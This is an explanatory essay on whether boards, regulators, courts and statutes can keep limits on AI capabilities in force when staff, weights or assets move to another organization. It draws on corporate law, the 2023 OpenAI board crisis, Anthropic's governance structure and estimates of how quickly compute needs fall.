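# Can safety decisions bind AI capabilities that can be rebuilt in another organization?

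## What a safety decision binds and how a capability can move

A safety decision is any choice or order that limits what an AI developer may train, use or release. Companies build the most capable AI systems, so most limits on those systems apply to companies. A board can vote to hold a model back. A regulator or a court can tell a developer to stop training, or to wait until it has added safeguards, and a legislature can write such a duty into law. These decisions target capabilities, meaning what an AI system can do regardless of which company owns the system.

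A company is identified by its name, registered address and directors, but its AI capabilities depend on files, machines and people's knowledge, some of which can move to another company within a month. Whether a safety decision still holds after such a move depends partly on law that courts and regulators developed long before AI, in dealing with debtors, landlords and former employees.

### The company as a legal person

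In law, a company is a separate person, so its property, contracts and debts generally belong to it and not to the people behind it. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Cedric Kushner Promotions, Ltd. v. King* (2001) that the basic purpose of incorporation is to create something legally distinct from the people who set the company up, own it or work for it. English law starts from the same principle. In the UK Supreme Court's *Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013), Lord Sumption traced it to *Salomon*, an 1897 decision that applied it even to a company that one man wholly owned and controlled.

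Companies with the same owner are also legally separate from one another. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dewberry Group, Inc. v. Dewberry Engineers Inc* (2025) concerned a property developer that had infringed a trademark. Dewberry Group had lost money for decades. It provided services to affiliates (companies under the same controller), which owned the buildings and booked the rent as their own income, and the owner kept Dewberry Group operating with cash. The trial court treated Dewberry Group and its affiliates as one company and awarded nearly $43 million of their combined profits. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the award because the plaintiff had sued only Dewberry Group, so only that company's profits were available. Courts can sometimes set the separation aside, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but the plaintiff had never tried to show the grounds for it.

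AI developers are also groups of related companies. In November 2026 a group of nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop the leading developers from building or deploying new models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, counts five companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the complaint's seven defendants. There are seven because OpenAI appears as both a company and a foundation, and SpaceX's AI unit appears as two companies. The list does not include Alphabet, which owns Google, or any company that a departing researcher might register next year.

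### Whom each kind of decision binds

A manager's decision not to release a model is an instruction to their staff, and it lasts until that manager or someone more senior changes it. A board vote has more weight because the company's officers must carry it out, but a later board can reverse it, and it does not bind an engineer who has resigned. Many developers also publish a safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards they will apply before they train or release stronger models. The framework is company policy, and the company can usually rewrite it. Outsiders can enforce it only where a separate law lets them, such as a statute requiring developers to follow what they have published.

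A regulator's order comes from outside the company, so the company cannot simply vote to revoke it. But the order is addressed to a particular party, and whether and how far it binds anyone else depends on the statute that gave the regulator its power.

The reach of a court injunction is easier to state, at least in the US federal courts. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues (2026), in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, reprint in full, gives a closed list. An injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them, provided that the person has actual notice of the order. (The November lawsuit is in a California state court, so the federal rule does not govern it.)

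Such an order binds employees only when they are "acting in that capacity", according to the Seventh Circuit's *National Spiritual Assembly v. National Spiritual Assembly* (2010), a federal appeals decision. Someone who resigns is therefore no longer bound as an employee, but may still be bound for acting in concert with the old company if they keep working with it. A judge also cannot bind outsiders just by naming them in an injunction, and the broad phrases that drafters add "really have no effect", according to the Fifth Circuit's *Le Tourneau Co. of Georgia v. National Labor Relations Board* (1945). The same court said that a sham sale to evade the order would fail.

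A statute, by contrast, binds anyone who fits its description. Suppose a legislature forbids anyone to train a model above a certain size without a licence. The ban covers a company founded the following week, and no one has to prove that the company is connected to an older one. But a statute ordinarily covers only conduct within the country and whatever foreign conduct the legislature has managed to include. A company can also arrange its affairs so as not to fit the description. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct that defeats a law's purpose without breaking it. The paper applies the term to the European Union's AI Act, where a company might stay outside the Act's scope, claim an exemption, or move into a more convenient category of system, risk or operator.

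### What carries a capability

A developer that wants to reproduce a capability needs some mixture of people, model weights, code, data, computing power and money. Weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that make up a model, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. Know-how is what staff have learned about building a model and can take with them without copying a file. Compute means both the hardware and the number of calculations needed to train or run a model. These inputs differ greatly in how easily they can be moved and how easily someone can prevent that.

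| Carrier | How it travels | Whether an authority can take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | By copying, at almost no cost; the original stays where it was | It can seize a disk or order deletion, but can hardly be sure that no other copy exists |
| Code and data | By copying, like weights | The same, and harder still after publication |
| People and know-how | A person moves; colleagues who stay keep what they know | No. A contract or an order can at most restrict what the person does |
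| Compute | Chips can only move, not multiply; a developer can also rent others elsewhere | Yes. Whoever holds the chips can shut a user out |
| Money | By transfer, and new investors can replace it | A court can freeze an account, but not the interest of other investors |

The contrast between files and chips comes largely from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A chip can do only so many calculations per second, so one person's use displaces another's, and its holder can exclude others by cutting the network connection or the power. Ideas and files have neither property. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. The paper rates the ability to exclude others as high for compute, medium for data, talent and trained models, and low for algorithms. The medium rating seems fair for the weights of a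 trained model that a company guards well, but too high for weights that have leaked.

Talent is hard to control for different reasons. Governments can count chips, but they have no good way to measure what a researcher knows, and freedom of association and thought rightly limits what they can do about it.

Control over compute also has a gap. Training a leading model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialized chips in a data center that may cost billions of dollars. Running one copy of a finished model takes far less computing power, and finding the computers it runs on is extremely difficult. Withholding chips therefore works much better against a team that leaves with know-how and has to train again than against a team that leaves with the weights.

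### Four routes to another organization

Staff can leave and found a new company, as the former OpenAI research executives who founded Anthropic did (Newsio, *Amazon backed Anthropic hit with class action lawsuit over copyright infringement*, 2024). Such a company starts with know-how, but it has to find its own chips and money, and it has no model weights unless somebody copied them.

An existing company can hire the team, and it may already have the chips and the money. One form of this is the acquihire, in which a company hires most of another company's team, and often licenses its technology, without buying the company. OpenAI's board faced the threat of a mass staff move to Microsoft in November 2023.

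The owner can also sell the assets. The buyer then gets the weights, code and data intact, and perhaps the data-center contracts, but the safety decision is still addressed to the seller, which is now a shell.

Finally, an independent rival can reach the same capability with no people, weights or files from the constrained company.

Founding a company, hiring a team and buying assets all draw on what the constrained company built, and the people under the constraint may have arranged the move to escape it. An English case from 1933 involved this kind of evasion. Mr Horne, a former managing director of the Gilford Motor Company, had promised not to compete with it in a certain area for five years after he left. He set up a competing business through a company named after his wife, who held the shares with an associate. The Court of Appeal ordered both him and the new company to stop. Lord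 Sumption's judgment in the UK Supreme Court draws a narrow principle from cases like this one. A court may disregard a company's separate legal status when someone already under a legal duty or restriction deliberately evades it by interposing a company they control.

For AI, the important words are "already under". Horne had made the promise himself. If a regulator orders a developer to stop training and one of its engineers resigns to start a rival, the engineer may never have owed a personal duty, in which case the new company has nothing to evade in Lord Sumption's sense. A new subsidiary formed by the developer would be a much easier case, because the developer is already under the order. Motive also matters, and people change jobs and owners sell businesses for many reasons unrelated to safety.

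The independent rival has not evaded the order, because the order never applied to it, and its arrival is ordinary competition. In *Regal Knitwear* (1945, reproduced on OpenJurist), a labor case, the Supreme Court said an injunction may not be so broad that it punishes people who act independently and whose rights no court has yet judged. That is fair to the rival, but a capability is just as dangerous when its owner came by it honestly. If the purpose of a decision is that nobody should have the capability yet, even a perfect rule against evasion will not stop independent rivals, and only a rule that covers every developer can.

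### Phoenix companies, successor liability and jurisdiction shopping

Three existing bodies of law deal with businesses that slip away from their obligations.

A phoenix company is a new company that carries on the business of an old one that was abandoned to escape its debts or duties. *Concerns about illegal phoenix activity*, guidance from Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, describes the usual method: directors transfer the business for little or nothing and leave the debts in the old company. For example, a roofing firm might owe its crew three months' wages. Its director could then sell the vans and customer list to a new company for a dollar, and the same crew would keep working under nearly the same name while the old firm went into liquidation. Continuing a failed business in a new company can also be legal, even with a similar name, structure and staff. An Australian Senate report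 finds that each working definition of the illegal kind centers on intent. Australia has had a government taskforce against the practice since 2014, according to the tax office's *About the Phoenix Taskforce*.

Successor liability rules determine when a company that takes over another's business also takes on its legal liabilities. In the United States, a buyer of only the assets generally does not. West's *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability* gives four exceptions: the buyer accepted the liability, the deal was in effect a merger, the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller, or the transaction was a fraudulent attempt to avoid the liability. West uses the example of the American arm of the company that made Hunter Wellington boots. Two buyers took substantially all its assets but not its New York office lease, and the landlord sued them after the rent stopped. In 2025 an appeals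 court let the claim proceed on the "mere continuation" theory, without deciding who would win.

Jurisdiction shopping means locating a company or an activity in a place because the rules there are weaker. Some American car owners do it by forming a company in Montana, which has no general sales tax, and registering an expensive car in the company's name. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warned early on that AI regulation could be counterproductive if it gave companies a reason to move to places with less onerous rules.

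### Paying for past harm and obeying a future limit

Most of the law on phoenix companies and successors developed around existing debts, such as unpaid wages, taxes or rent. A safety decision usually requires a company to refrain from doing a particular thing in the future. These obligations are easy to confuse because in both cases the complaint is that the new company is "really" the old one.

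Suppose a developer is under an order not to train a larger model, and it sells its weights and code. A court might find that the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller and make it compensate people the old model harmed. That finding would not by itself require the buyer to obey the order. Whether the buyer must obey depends on the order's scope, whether the buyer acted in concert with the seller, and whether the sale was a sham. Conversely, a licensing statute may bind the buyer as it binds every other developer, even if the buyer owes nothing for what the seller did. A clause making successors "liable" may therefore require the buyer to pay for past harm without restricting what it trains next.

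The court stopped Mr Horne's company from competing, which held the company to a limit that he had accepted. But Lord Sumption observed that the same facts would not have entitled Horne's personal creditors to collect their debts from the company's assets.

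## A company's own decision and the threat that staff will leave

A board's decision to limit work does not bind staff who resign. If a rival offers to hire the whole team, the directors may have to choose between dropping the limit and seeing the work continue at a company they do not control. OpenAI's board faced a very similar choice in November 2023, although it had dismissed its chief executive and had not ordered any work to stop.

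### Five days at OpenAI

Few boards have had as much legal freedom to put safety before profit as OpenAI's. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors choose their own successors. In 2019 the directors moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and they kept control of it. Microsoft committed up to $13 billion and owned 49% of the subsidiary but had no seat on the board. Investors received a written warning that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Fried and Reiter (2026), working from press reports and company statements, conclude in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the directors apparently had no obligation except to the nonprofit's mission. That mission was to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, in a way that is safe and benefits all of humanity.

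On the morning of Friday, November 17, the board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. At noon the four directors other than Altman and Brockman told Altman on a video call that he was being removed as chief executive and as a director. Brockman resigned in protest. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which had learned of the dismissal only moments before the announcement, publicly reaffirmed the partnership while privately pressing for Altman's return.

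Other investors and OpenAI's own senior managers did too. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that letting the company die could not be their duty. One director replied that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission".

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that it stood by its decision to remove Altman. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it, "together with colleagues", to lead a new AI research team.

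On Monday 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman three days earlier and now publicly regretted it. The board gave in on Wednesday, November 22. Altman returned as chief executive, and D'Angelo was the only director who kept his seat. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

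The director's reply to Kwon makes sense only if the capability would have disappeared along with the company. By Monday the board could no longer safely assume that. If the board had held firm and the signatories had kept their word, the board would have controlled a company of about 70 people while the other 700 worked for Microsoft, whose directors answer to ordinary shareholders. Giving in at least let the nonprofit keep legal control of OpenAI, so even a director who cared only about safety had a reason to yield.

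Some of the people Fried and Reiter describe as the most safety-minded later left OpenAI anyway. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence and Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab, and both companies could compete with OpenAI.

### How far the dismissal was about safety

Early press reports described a clash between people who wanted to sell products quickly and people who feared what the products might do. Witnesses in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI mostly talked about honesty. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence to show the directors what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, RTÉ reported. Toner said the dismissal began with an approach from Sutskever. She attributed it to a pattern of behavior involving "honesty and candor" rather than a single act, according to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) summary from the courtroom.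 She also said she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter.

Murati made a similar complaint. She testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Altman denied it. He told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and blamed misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

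Candor matters to safety because a board that learns of a product from social media cannot decide whether to hold it back. But these witnesses described a dispute over trust and oversight, and none of the testimony above concerns an order to stop training or withhold a particular model. The episode is therefore good evidence about a board's power over its staff but only indirect evidence about a safety limit. Staff who would not accept the sudden loss of their chief executive might have accepted a three-month delay to one release. However, dismissing a chief executive is about the most ordinary power a board has, and this board could not keep its decision in force for a week.

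### Staff and suppliers with a stake in profits

One explanation starts from a 2017 paper by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a company gives up some profit to avoid polluting a river. A bidder who plans to pollute can offer shareholders a higher price for their shares. Small shareholders know that their own decisions won't settle the outcome, so they feel little responsibility for the river and sell. The directors foresee this and drop the commitment first to keep control of the company. The obvious remedy is to take power away from shareholders, as OpenAI's founders had done.

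*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that OpenAI had guarded against the wrong people and that the real threat came from "superstakeholders", staff and suppliers who have a stake in future profits and provide something the company cannot do without. OpenAI's staff provided rare skills. Microsoft provided compute, and Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

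The staff's financial interests fit this account. They held shares that they could seldom sell. A sale of staff shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital, which closed in February 2024, valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. During the crisis, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy staff shares and considering valuing the company's equity at zero. In testimony in 2026, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI confirmed a stake worth more than $10 million, The American Bazaar (2026) reported, and Sutskever put his own at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News.

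Sutskever is also hard for the theory to explain. He had a stake in the company and still initiated the dismissal, then changed sides within three days. We also can't tell from 700 signatures how many people were protecting their shares. Some may have been loyal to Altman or angry at a dismissal that nobody had properly explained to them, and some may not have wanted to stay if their colleagues left. The chapter acknowledges that its reconstruction is speculation.

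A stake in profits may explain why staff objected, but the objection worked because they had another employer to go to. Microsoft had the chips and the money, and it assured jobs for everyone at OpenAI. Staff on plain salaries could also have threatened to leave. One remedy in the chapter is to grant staff more shares if the company meets safety goals. Another is to raise money through bonds that the company need not repay if it keeps to its social purpose, and to use the proceeds to pay staff and suppliers in cash. Both would change what people want from the company, but not who else would hire them. Part of this point appears in the chapter, which predicts that employees who doubt the warnings about AI may choose a company that pays more and asks less of them. The chapter also notes that safety is hard to measure, and that a harm may appear long after a three-year share award has paid out.

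Whether OpenAI could have managed without Microsoft was disputed at the trial. OpenAI used recorded testimony from McCauley and Murati to show that its leaders had believed huge outside investment was necessary. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, agreed that commercial AI products needed a great deal of computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. If Campbell is right, a nonprofit that did research without selling products would have been much harder to threaten, but it would have had less influence over the most capable models because other companies would have built them.

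### Directors who do too much

Critics usually say that directors with a social mission give way to investors and staff. Fried and Reiter accept that these directors, whom they call "guardians," can give way, and add that they can also do too much. Guardians choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of the mission. Because nobody can dismiss them and nothing rewards them for good results, they may harm both the investors and the mission.

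Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 that board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream there forever. The board's attempt to end the sales had helped make them permanent. The board could refuse to renew the license, but Unilever could keep the licensee in business without the board's consent.

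Fried and Reiter see the same double failure at OpenAI. The first half is easy to accept, because the investors came close to losing everything. The second half, that OpenAI became less safe, is plausible but harder to show. Most of the directors who had acted against Altman lost their seats, and several cautious researchers eventually left. But the researchers' departures came later, and the authors themselves say only that the crisis may have caused or hastened them. The sample is also tiny, since Fried and Reiter know of only two companies that have ever had guardians whom investors could not remove. (Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.)

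OpenAI's nonprofit still controls the business, under commitments made to two state attorneys general in 2025, and one of its committees can halt a model's release. Fried and Reiter doubt that the present directors will use such powers aggressively soon. Engineers could take an abandoned project to another company or start their own, and OpenAI's staff quickly threatened to do so in 2023.

### Leaving for the sake of safety

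People also leave AI companies because they want more focus on safety. The former OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic committed it to safety from the start. If OpenAI had been able to stop its researchers from joining or founding a rival, it could have stopped them too. So a rule that simply makes it harder to leave an AI company would also make it harder for people who think their employer is being reckless to leave, and would take away one of their few ways to put pressure on it.

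But by leaving to found a more cautious company, they also added another competing developer of leading models, with the same need for chips and customers as the company they had left. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to describe its business to investors in a filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the core plan in that filing as using AI to build better AI. On his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this.

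### Who can overrule Anthropic's trustees

In 2023 Anthropic also created a group of guardians, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with five trustees. It intended the trustees to have no financial interest in the company (Anthropic, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). The trust owns a special class of stock that elects some of the company's directors, and by early 2026 it could choose four of the seven. On some matters, which Anthropic had not made public, a decision could require either 61% of the directors or the consent of one particular director elected by investors. Four of seven is 57%, so on those matters the trust's directors could block a decision but not make one by themselves.

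Investors could also remove the trustees, because a large enough majority of stockholders could rewrite the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this a kill switch. The lawyers who designed the trust call it a kind of failsafe. They explain in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the required majority grows over time because commitment matters more as the technology becomes more powerful. Fried and Reiter could not find the exact majority required. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which relies on automated checks of documents, says that one of two routes to such a change required 75% of the relevant votes before November 2025. A later Longterm Wiki entry gives 85% from then on.

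The arrangement made a blowup like OpenAI's less likely. Trustees who know that investors can remove them will probably avoid extreme steps, and investors who hold that power have less reason to fear putting in money. But the trustees could keep a limit in place only as long as a large share of the investors tolerated it. Fried and Reiter expect that investors would leave the trustees alone if humanity were truly at risk, partly for fear of public criticism. They may be too optimistic, because in a real dispute the investors and the trustees would probably disagree about whether the risk was real, and the investors would have a great deal of money at stake. The arrangement also left a gap if the trustees allowed too much. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter points out that stockholders could sue the trustees but would be very unlikely to sue them for allowing something unsafe and profitable.

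The stock market listing changed who holds the override. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for the share sale, sets out five classes of stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how they work.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
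| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on most matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Ordinary investors can no longer outvote anyone. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. So the staff, whom the *Harvard Law Review* chapter counts among the main dangers to a company's mission, now have a formal role in overruling the trust that protects it. This could make the company more or less cautious, depending on what the staff believe. The founders' share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic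 from then on.

Anthropic's suppliers have a large financial interest in the company but little voting power. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google invested about $10 billion around the time of the listing, and that Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and has offered to help finance it, bought about $1 billion of stock. A supplier without votes still has leverage, as Microsoft did with OpenAI in 2023, when it had no vote on the board.

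### When a rival will do what one company refuses

Suppose the staff stay and the limit holds. Fried and Reiter argue that it will still do little good if only one or two companies have guardians, because "unguarded" firms will rush to take the profitable work that guarded ones give up.

Anthropic's conduct lends this some support. It used to pause development of a model it might class as dangerous. In February 2026 it said it would end this practice if a competitor had released a comparable or better model, according to a newspaper report that Fried and Reiter cite. Mowshowitz finds the same attitude in the share filing, in that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do but will slow down only if the whole industry does. These statements show how one company expects to behave under competition, but they do not prove that it had no choice.

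A limit at one company can still delay a capability until the next company catches up, which could take a long time when one developer is far ahead. Fried and Reiter note that several rivals have caught up with OpenAI or may have passed it, so a pause there would now achieve less than it would have in 2023.

Customers as well as staff can put pressure on a company's limits, and one of Anthropic's customers was the US military. The company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the government refused to accept any restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

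On August 27, 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one of the two sanctions was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). On September 25, an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning is a problem for any supplier that wants to enforce a limit after delivery, because it would need the kind of control the government objected to. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

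The rulings concern how the government treated Anthropic, not whether Anthropic's refusal changed what the Pentagon could obtain. That depends on what terms other suppliers accepted and when. If a rival with a comparable model agreed to unrestricted use within weeks, the refusal only made the military switch suppliers and wait a few weeks. If the other capable suppliers insisted on the same two limits, the military would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or build its own.

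## Estimating how fast a capability can be rebuilt

An analyst can estimate how long a limit on one company delays a capability by listing the other organizations that could reach it, working out when each would do so, and taking the earliest date.

Suppose a regulator orders a developer to shelve a finished model. Staff who left would need 18 months to build an equal one, the nearest rival is five months behind, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model within a week. The order delays the capability by five months if the weights stay secure, and by at most a week if they are stolen. Stopping the staff from leaving would add no delay, because the rival would have an equal model 13 months before they did. If the nearest rival were three years behind, keeping the staff could extend the delay from 18 months to three years.

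The departing team's rebuild date is the hardest to estimate because the team has to replace several things, some of which depend on others. For example, it needs money before it can get chips, and chips before it can train.

### What a departing team has to replace

A team that leaves its company loses access to that company's chips. If another large company hires the team, as Microsoft offered to do with OpenAI's staff in 2023, the team may have chips again within days. A new company has to rent chips or build a data center. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it built its first large data center in 122 days in 2024, but few companies could build one that fast, even if they had the money.

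Well-known researchers can raise money quickly, but not as much as leading developers spend. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion about three months after its launch, and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion after about five. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026. At that rate, $2 billion would last less than three weeks. The comparison is a little unfair to newcomers, because Anthropic also needs chips to serve its many customers.

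Researchers need chips for experiments as well as for the final training run, because they can't tell which ideas work without testing them. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If a whole research team moved to a company with a tenth of the chips, it would make progress at roughly a third of its old speed, since 0.1 to the power 0.45 is about 0.35. If only a tenth of the team moved and had a hundredth of the chips, progress would fall to about 4% of the original speed. The exponents are assumptions, so these figures are rough.

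Of the inputs needed to rebuild a capability, a departing team is most likely to already have the core staff, and the UK competition authority has treated a team as the core of an AI business. But three senior researchers may know why a training method works without knowing how to keep thousands of chips running for months, and hiring people who do can take months. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, which considers whole companies trying to move abroad, judges that the expertise in people's heads is "probably insufficient to compete" with the developers that remain. Rebuilding one known capability is easier than keeping up with developers that are still improving, because the target is fixed.

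Departing staff also know recent methods that outsiders lack and that developers guard closely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Departing staff gradually lose this advantage, however, because their former colleagues keep learning things after they leave.

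Much of the data is easier to replace. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites an estimate that the world's stock of text is about 300 trillion tokens (small pieces of words), when leading models seemed to use around 15 trillion. A new team can collect and clean public text as others have done. Practice tasks for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, are harder to replace. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has thousands of these task environments (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Nobody can memorize thousands of environments, so the team would have to write or buy new ones, which probably takes months.

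### A worked example

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. As researchers find better ways to train, the compute needed for a fixed result falls. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports an early measurement for image classifiers. Between 2012 and 2019, the number of operations needed to train a classifier to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, fell by a factor of 44, or about 1.7-fold a year.

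Estimates for language models are higher. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a figure of about threefold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at about sixfold, in these steps:

1. They use scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability.
2. They assume that capability equals k × log(training compute) + b. Here k is how strongly capability responds to compute, and b is the quality of the training methods.
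3. They estimate k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training recipe, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. The average k is 0.168.
4. With k fixed, they find that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The table starts with a result that needs 10²⁶ operations today. It shows how that requirement falls at different rates, and how long a team limited to 10²⁵ operations would have to wait. The wait in years is the logarithm of the shortfall, here tenfold, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the requirement falls each year.

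| Yearly improvement | Needed in one year | Needed in two years | Wait for a team with 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (the older estimate) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 4-fold (from Llama 2 alone) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 20 months |
| 6-fold (the central estimate) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 20-fold (from Llama 3.1 alone) | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 9 months |

Suppose that one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, achieves in practice. A 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 29,000 chips. At the central rate, the same result would take about 4,800 chips a year later and about 800 after two years. The price of computing also falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so the cost of achieving that result would fall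 almost eightfold a year.

The central estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year, which is so wide mainly because the three Llama families give such different values of k. They distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out.

The table also assumes the team always has the newest methods. A team whose methods are six months old needs about 2.4 times as much compute as the leaders for the same result, and a team a year behind needs six times as much. If it stays a year behind, it waits 27 months instead of 15. A group that has just resigned starts with almost no lag but may fall behind later, while an outside team starts with whatever lag it already had.

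The assumption that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale may also be wrong. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his made-up example, a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵. If this pattern is common, a small team gets less from each advance, and as runs get smaller, the requirement falls more slowly than the table shows.

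However, progress may now be faster than the historical data imply. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic is probably already progressing at more than twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. If efficiency gains doubled in speed everywhere, they would rise from sixfold to 36-fold a year, and the 15-month wait would shrink to about eight months. But a speedup inside one company, using methods it keeps secret, increases its lead over everyone else. METR attributes 80% of the speedup to AI, while Tadepalli puts AI's share below half once the growth in Anthropic's research compute is counted. If Tadepalli is right, a team that leaves without chips loses more of the speedup than METR's estimate implies.

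### How much compute the 2026 Claude models used

The starting figure is hard to choose because developers usually keep their training compute secret. Anthropic partly disclosed its own in December 2026, after OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations, counting reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage as saying, "In many cases they used considerably less."

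Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more. Nesov guesses that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, an equally capable model would take about 10²⁶ with methods developed later in 2026.

Another developer might need more compute than Anthropic did. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic can't check this because it doesn't have its peers' figures.

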